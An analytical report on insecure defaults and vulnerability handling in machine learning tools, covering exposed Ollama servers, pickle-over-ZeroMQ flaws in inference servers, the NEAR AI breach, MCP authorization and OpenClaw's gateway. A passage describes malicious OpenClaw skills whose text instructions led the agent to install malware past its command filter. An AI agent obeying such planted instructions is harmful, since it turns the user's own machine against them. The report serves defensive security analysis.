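Default settings are easier to compare because anyone can install a program and see whether it asks for a login. Many machine learning tools, such as Dask, have less secure defaults than the current versions of Redis and Elasticsearch, which block unauthorized users unless the operator changes the settings. But Hadoop, which is cluster software like Dask, still leaves its login off by default. The evidence supports the claim that these tools have worse defaults than most modern network servers, but not that they are worse than other cluster software.

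Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in login for programs that send it requests, so whether it is safe by default depends on how someone installs it. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ollama listens only on localhost when people install it directly, but its official Docker image listens on all interfaces, and the standard command for starting the image also publishes the port.

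### What internet scans can establish

Critics of these defaults often cite the number of servers visible on the internet. For Ollama, the published figures differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they count different things. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) relied on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Wang and colleagues also started from search engine entries but then checked which servers still responded. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted every host seen during 293 days of scanning. Xu and colleagues scanned almost every day for a year, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) took a one-day snapshot.

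| Source | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | All hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Hou and colleagues | Search engine entries, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Xu and colleagues | All addresses seen in a year | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses on an average day | 13,254 |
| Wang and colleagues | Search engine entries | 100,706 |
| Wang and colleagues | Entries that still responded | 8,103 |
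| Censys | Hosts on one day, September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same, without likely decoys | 10,600 |

A running total of addresses keeps growing even if the number of exposed servers stays the same. In Xu and colleagues' data, 26.4% of addresses each appeared on only one day, and a rented machine counts twice if its address changes. Search engine entries can also be out of date. Five days after Hou and colleagues' count, Xu and colleagues scanned directly and found 16,821 servers, their highest daily figure.

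Even a server that responds may be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers and security companies set up to imitate a vulnerable server and record attacks. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes one that imitates Ollama without running a language model. The decoy returns a plausible list of models, answers simple prompts from prepared rules, and waits almost a minute to simulate loading a new model. Xu and colleagues' scan requested only each server's version and list of models, so it could easily have counted decoys like this as real servers.

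Censys found 21,100 hosts, more than half of them on one Amazon network where over 70% of the hosts appeared to offer at least 49 different services. Real servers seldom offer that many, so Censys excluded every host with more than 45, which halved the total. It then sent two queries to the remaining hosts, and only about 1,500 responded to either.

Decoys could also explain an odd result in Xu and colleagues' data. The most common version of Ollama over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024, which is slightly too old to include the fix for a serious remote code execution flaw. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of neglected servers, and they may be right. But someone running a decoy would also have a good reason to advertise that version.

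Other servers are public on purpose. Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 language-model services, including 9,729 Gradio pages, which people often use to share demonstrations. The count also includes 24,531 Jupyter Notebook servers, but a visible server may still require a login, as nearly all of those in Karl and colleagues' scan did.

A scan can show that something at an address responded like a particular program at a particular time, and a careful scan can also show whether it required a login. Scans can't reach servers behind firewalls, so they can't show what share of all operators made a mistake. The totals for Ollama therefore don't prove that its users are more careless than MongoDB's were in 2015.

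### Whether repairs are slower

Ayala and Garcia offer the most direct comparison, and the gap they found looks large. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the machine learning flaws on huntr but 99.7% of the others. Reviews of machine learning reports took 85.7 days on average, and only 1.3% ended within a day. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) found that 19% to 22% of bounty reports for open-source projects in general closed within a day.

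Much of the difference may come from how Ayala and Garcia formed the groups. Their machine learning reports run from September 2023 to February 2025, and the other reports from September 2021 to September 2023. When they stopped collecting data, the newest machine learning reports had only just become public, while all the others were at least about 17 months old. huntr had also changed owners between the two periods. huntr's administrators can validate a report themselves, so some "unfixed" flaws may be ones the maintainer never accepted.

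The review times are also suspicious, because they suggest that reviewers were at least partly working to a deadline. Of the machine learning reports, 81.5% took between one and three months, with an average close to the 90 days that organisations commonly allow.

An average of 85.7 days isn't slow compared with other software. *SoK* examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives suppliers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. However, this is the time until a fix came out, whereas Ayala and Garcia measured the time until a review ended.

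Older studies disagree about whether flaws in machine learning software are harder to fix. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) concludes that flaws in general software, such as Linux and OpenSSL, take more complex work to fix than those in machine learning libraries. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), a study of 3,049 flaws, concludes that those in deep learning systems are harder to find and fix. Studies in this field have often lacked a control group. *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects* (2022) points out that a 2017 study, which found that developers fixed nearly 70% of machine learning bugs within a month, did not check how long ordinary bugs took.

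Operators may be a bigger cause of delay than maintainers. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions of Ollama without the fixes for five known flaws. By the end of the study, at most 2.9% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Any decoys among them would lower the upgrade rate, because their owners have no reason to update them. Without the same measurement for an ordinary program, the result is evidence that operators maintain Ollama poorly, but it doesn't show that they maintain it worse than other software.

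### Who produced the evidence

Companies that sell security products produced much of this evidence. Protect AI owned huntr when people submitted the machine learning reports that Ayala and Garcia studied. Two of the five researchers on Wang and colleagues' paper worked for 360, a Chinese security company, and Censys ends its article by recommending its own scanning service. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, but they give the companies a reason to emphasize the largest numbers.

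Maintainers and independent researchers have confirmed several important findings. Anyscale agreed that anyone who could reach Ray could run code on it, and PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in their restricted loader. Maintainers have acknowledged 11 of the more than 20 new flaws that Dong and colleagues' system found. University researchers Xu and colleagues confirmed that thousands of apparent Ollama servers are visible on any given day, but they did not confirm how many are genuine.

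Elzer and colleagues, also at a university, confirmed that attackers are interested in such servers. Their four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions in 84 days. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, but some were attempts to run code or install cryptocurrency-mining software. The size of the ShadowRay campaigns against Ray is less certain, because the evidence for it still seems to come largely from Oligo itself.

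## Whether the gap is closing

It is easier to see whether machine learning software is improving than how it compares with other software, which nobody has settled. Inference servers and agent tools are a good test because their developers could learn from two decades of warnings about pickle and from the histories of MongoDB and Redis. Many repeated the old mistakes, but some then corrected them much faster than the database developers had.

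### A flaw that spread by copying

In 2024 researchers at Oligo, the company that reported the ShadowRay attacks, examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for its Llama language models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library that passes messages between programs. Its Python version has a function that both receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. Llama Stack called this function on a connection that required no login, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

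Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, reports that the researchers then found nearly identical code in four other inference servers: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, had the flaw too. Copying explains at least part of this. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both projects. Oligo gives no evidence of copying for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same function because it was convenient.

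Copied source code is even harder to track than a vendored library. It isn't part of any package, so tools that list components miss it, and fixes to the original project don't reach the copy. Oligo blames the pace of development and developers' emphasis on speed, and adds that documentation rarely warns about functions like this one. The case supports several of the six explanations.

The projects repaired the flaw in different ways:

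| Project | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left the old engine as it was and relied on a new one | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message | May 2025 |
| Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | By November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | By November 2025 |

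JSON and msgpack, a more compact format of the same kind, remove the danger because neither can make the receiving program call a function. NVIDIA's developers instead used HMAC, in which the sender computes a short code from the message and a shared secret. Someone without the secret can't produce a valid code. IPython Parallel does something close to this by default. Adding HMAC takes less rewriting than switching formats, but anyone who steals the secret may be able to run code on every machine that accepts it.

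Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records that the maintainers decided not to fix it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the new default engine didn't have the flaw while anyone still running the old one across several machines remained exposed. The maintainers' GitHub advisory, which explains their decision, lists 0.10.0 as the patched version.

Oligo's timeline gives the month of each fix but not of each report, so it can't show which maintainers responded fastest. The delay between projects is more worrying, since the other fixes came seven or eight months after Meta's. DigiconAsia lists the repaired versions as 0.0.41 for Llama Stack and 0.18.2 for TensorRT-LLM. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two conflicting severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

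Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, though, and Oligo identified only some of these as belonging to inference servers.

### SGLang after the warning

SGLang is a useful test of what happens after publicity. The project lists xAI, LinkedIn and Google Cloud among its users.

On 12 March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published three more in SGLang. Two were in features that combined ZeroMQ and pickle without requiring a login, as before. The third was in a script for replaying crash records, and an attacker could exploit it only by getting someone to run the script on a malicious file. Orca Security, whose researcher found the flaws, reported that the maintainers had not responded and that no official patch existed.

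A contributor proposed a fix a week after the disclosure, in zwang86 (2026), *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, and the maintainers accepted it on 27 March. The fix kept pickle but passed messages through a restricted loader.

More flaws emerged over the next four months. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) appeared on 18 May, more than six weeks after CERT/CC notified the maintainers, who had not replied. One of the flaws was another pickle loader, on a connection that listened on all network interfaces by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) followed in July. It covers a backup feature for models that run across several machines, which again used pickle over an open ZeroMQ connection with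 no login.

Two weeks later CERT/CC described six more flaws. One bypassed the restricted loader, which relied on an incomplete blocklist of functions. Scanners for pickle files have the same weakness. Another arose because SGLang could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader when it updated a model's weights, which undid PyTorch's safer default for those files.

Eight of the 13 flaws across the four disclosures involved pickle or dill, a similar format. All 13 became public before a fix was available. Most of the eight affected only operators who had turned on a particular feature. SGLang's maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack. Operators could already turn pickle off for messages between SGLang's processes, but it was still on by default at the end of July.

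OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), published in October, describes another flaw, which did not involve pickle. SGLang evaluated text as code, a habit that `eval` encourages, and this let attackers run Python code. The earliest affected version, 0.5.10, is also the one that repaired the March flaws.

In November an attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that runs language models for customers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how the attacker moved from one inference server into other systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users, and reached 18 agents on an older service, whose data included chat histories. On 8 November the attacker could also have watched requests as the server processed them, even those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI revoked two customers' API keys that had appeared in logs. Because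 the victim itself disclosed the breach, the report is better evidence of harm than a count of open ports.

SGLang has since reached version 1.0, but its *Environment Variables* page, as of early December 2026, still lists 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface, as the server's default address. The same page tells operators to keep one kind of cached file in a folder that only trusted users can write to, because SGLang loads those files as code. The warning is sensible but again leaves the protection to the operator.

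### How the Model Context Protocol added authorization

Agent tools let a language model take actions such as reading files, sending messages or running commands. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools such as a calendar search and a client inside the user's assistant calls them.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, had no framework for authorization, the rules that determine who may use what. Descope, a company that sells login software, explains that early clients and servers ran together in a local, controlled environment and did not need anything complex. Earlier tools had assumed that everything on their network could be trusted, and MCP made the same assumption about a single machine. The assumption failed for MCP, as it had for those tools, when organisations began to run MCP servers remotely.

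The designers reacted quickly. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change log, they added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 in the revision of 26 March 2025. OAuth lets a user give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. The revision came less than five months after the first version, whereas Ray's users waited two years for a login after Anyscale said it planned one.

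Three months later the designers dealt with a subtler danger. Suppose an assistant uses a company's calendar server and also a recipe server run by a stranger. Under the June 2025 rules, access to the calendar works roughly like this:

1. The assistant asks the company's login service for a token and names the calendar server as the place where it will use the token.
2. The user logs in and approves the request.
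3. The login service issues a token marked for the calendar server.
4. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the calendar server checks that the token is meant for it.

The June revision of the Model Context Protocol requires an assistant to name the server it wants to use when it requests an access token. Without that rule, a recipe server might obtain a token that also opens the user's calendar, and the change log gives this risk as the reason for the rule. The same revision added a page of security advice. In November 2025, the protocol's designers let assistants request extra permissions only when they need them, which is a form of least privilege.

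Another revision followed on 28 July 2026. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists six changes to the OAuth rules, including a check on which login service issued a response. Tigera, which sells security software, thinks all six fix real problems, but points out that the protocol still doesn't cover an agent's own identity, permission for individual requests, or records of what an agent did, so operators have to supply these themselves. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that authorization is complicated because so many parties can be involved. An ordinary login involves only two, but a single MCP deployment can involve a user, a host program and several clients and servers, sometimes in different organisations.

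The Model Context Protocol designers have also finished an extension that lets an organisation set up its employees' access centrally. It should help large companies most, because they already have someone to manage logins.

These changes improve the rules for servers that choose to check their users. But the Model Context Protocol specification described authorization as optional, so a server could follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone. The designers made it optional because a server that only communicates with a program on the same machine may not need OAuth. Optional authorization is still not a secure default, and Hadoop's optional login shows that such a protection can stay switched off for a long time.

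### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. They send it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service, and it can read files, use a browser and run commands. Its central component, the gateway, is a small server that passes messages between these services, the language model and the user's machine. The project began in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January 2026. Within weeks more than 200,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub.

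At first the Clawdbot gateway could run without a login. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS, warned of more than 900 such gateways on the internet.

Sources disagree about the program's original network setting. ClawDocs' *Security Hardening*, an unofficial guide, says the program used to listen on all network interfaces by default. *Security Risk*, another unofficial page, says the default was localhost only and blames users who changed it. Both could be right if the default depended on how the program was installed, as it does with Ollama.

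A localhost setting would not have protected everyone. OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from its own machine without a login, but many operators put a reverse proxy in front of it, and the proxy forwarded strangers' requests from that same machine. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities* explains that the gateway then treated every visitor as local. Adding a proxy, which vLLM's maintainers recommend as a protection, could therefore have made OpenClaw less safe.

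The maintainers changed the default within days of the late-January reports. Version 2026.1.29 removed the option to run the gateway without authentication, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). It required a token or password, except for users whom the private-network service Tailscale had already identified. It also stopped treating proxied visitors as local by default. This broke some existing set-ups, and the maintainers labelled it a breaking change.

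OpenClaw's maintainers made its login compulsory about three months after the project launched. MongoDB's developers took years to make a comparable change, and even Redis took several months. OpenClaw's maintainers had an advantage because their users had not yet built years of scripts around the old behaviour, but their speed still weakens the argument that a popular tool can't make its login compulsory.

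The new login also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) describes one, rated 9.8 out of 10, in versions before 2026.2.2. The gateway skipped a check on the connecting device if the request contained a token, without first validating the token.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April. The gateway accounted for 121 of them, including seven critical ones. Another 119 concerned OpenClaw's 15 connections to messaging services. Each connection had its own code for deciding whose messages to accept, and the recurring mistake was to identify people by details they could change, such as names. A further 77 involved the command filter, which tried to recognise permitted commands from their text, even though the same command can be written in many ways.

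Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of this to the choice to have each part of OpenClaw handle trust separately. As a result, fixing one part did little to stop an attack that combined several. Requiring a login is a large improvement, but it can't correct that design.

OpenClaw also has an equivalent of the file that carries code. Users can install "skills", which include written instructions that the agent treats as coming from the operator. ClawDocs' *Security Overview* reports that people found 341 malicious skills in one week around the start of February. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that led the agent to install malware without passing through the command filter. A safer file format wouldn't help, because the danger is in ordinary text that the model follows.

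The maintainers kept tightening the defaults. According to the OpenClaw release notes, a test version from the end of March blocks the installation of a plugin or a skill's dependencies if a scan finds something critical or fails to finish. Users can override this with an option that has "dangerously" in its name. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary installation listens only on localhost, and on most messaging services a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The container version still accepts outside connections by default, and the maintainers tell operators to combine it with a login.

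Counts of visible gateways grew despite these changes. ClawDocs reports that Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January and another company counted 40,214 two days later. It also cites JFrog for a February count of 42,665, of which 93.4% had a serious authentication flaw. *ASTELD* (August 2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 gateways on the internet, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws.

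These figures probably aren't comparable, because the two counts define a vulnerable gateway differently and, as with Ollama, the totals depend on the method. If they were comparable, the vulnerable share would have fallen from 93.4% to about 3%. Even then, 15,000 machines that strangers could take over would be a serious problem.

### Security teams, foundations and audits

vLLM and SGLang make an unusually close comparison, because they do the same job and share some code. vLLM has had a security team since December 2024 and, like PyTorch and Ray, now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. SGLang's maintainers, by contrast, gave no response before any of the four disclosures in 2026. They did repair the March flaws soon after publication, so their silence doesn't mean that they ignored every report. But operators had to wait with a public flaw and no patch.

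Comparing two projects can't prove that governance makes the difference, especially as vLLM also has Red Hat's help. But the comparison is consistent with the Scorecard results for research software, where projects run by a foundation or community scored better.

Having a security team doesn't guarantee safe defaults either. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, tested the authentication code of vLLM 0.33.0 on 9 November and found that the API key still didn't protect the usage statistics or an endpoint that runs the model. The maintainers document this gap, which remained almost two years after the security team began.

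Published threat models are becoming more common. OpenClaw now has one, along with a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings. The command is more useful than a written warning because it examines the operator's own machine. Outside audits have also helped, as with Gradio 5 and safetensors. However, an audit covers only the code that existed at the time, and projects like SGLang add features so quickly that much of an audit may soon be out of date.

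### Finding flaws and writing them with AI

AI has made it easier to find flaws in machine learning tools. Dong and colleagues' system, for example, found more than twice as many flaws in AI projects as a conventional scanner combined with a language model. The system starts with a known flaw and looks for variants elsewhere, so it is well suited to problems like ShadowMQ. If someone had run a system like this after Meta's repair in October 2024, the other projects might not have needed another seven months.

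The large backlog at Patch the Planet suggests that repairs are the bottleneck. OpenClaw's maintainers received 150 advisories in 12 days in February while they were still merging repairs for the previous 73. It isn't clear how many of these came from AI, but the figures show how reports can outpace repairs at a small project when flaws become easy to find.

AI coding tools may also copy mistakes, as people do. Oligo warns that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. A developer who asks how to send Python objects between machines could receive the same ZeroMQ function that caused ShadowMQ, without a comment citing its source. Oligo offers no measurements, so this is only a plausible risk. It is more plausible if developers seldom mention security to their AI assistants, as the small study of such assistants found.

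An invented example shows how the two effects interact. A project's developers add 20 flaws a month and repair 20, so the total stays the same. With AI, they write twice as much code of the same quality and add 40 flaws a month. AI also finds 60 flaws a month, but the maintainers have time to repair only 30. The total now rises by 10 a month, and the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows by 30. If AI also helped the maintainers repair 50 a month, the total would fall by 10 a month.

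Volunteer projects are more likely to be in the first position, and companies with paid staff in the second. AI could therefore narrow the gap for some machine learning tools and widen it for others.

### Signs in each direction

| Period | Signs that the gap is closing | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Meta removes pickle from Llama Stack's messages; vLLM forms a security team | MCP starts without authorization rules |
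| 2025 | PyTorch restricts model loading by default; MCP adopts OAuth; Ray gains an optional login | Oligo reports the same flaw in six projects; OpenClaw's first version lets users run it without a login |
| January to June 2026 | OpenClaw makes its login compulsory | CERT/CC publishes six SGLang flaws, five involving pickle or dill |
| July to December 2026 | MCP strengthens its rules; Ray schedules a login for every cluster | SGLang still uses pickle by default in July; an attacker breaks into NEAR AI; vLLM's key still leaves some addresses open |

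The left-hand column lists mostly corrections, and the right-hand column includes several mistakes that developers made after the lessons were public. Maintainers now seem to correct dangerous defaults sooner after people complain, but there is much less evidence that new tools start with safe defaults.

Ray 2.61 will be an early test of whether a cluster tool can keep a mandatory login once users start to complain. A broader test will come in December 2027, when the European Union's requirement for secure defaults takes effect.
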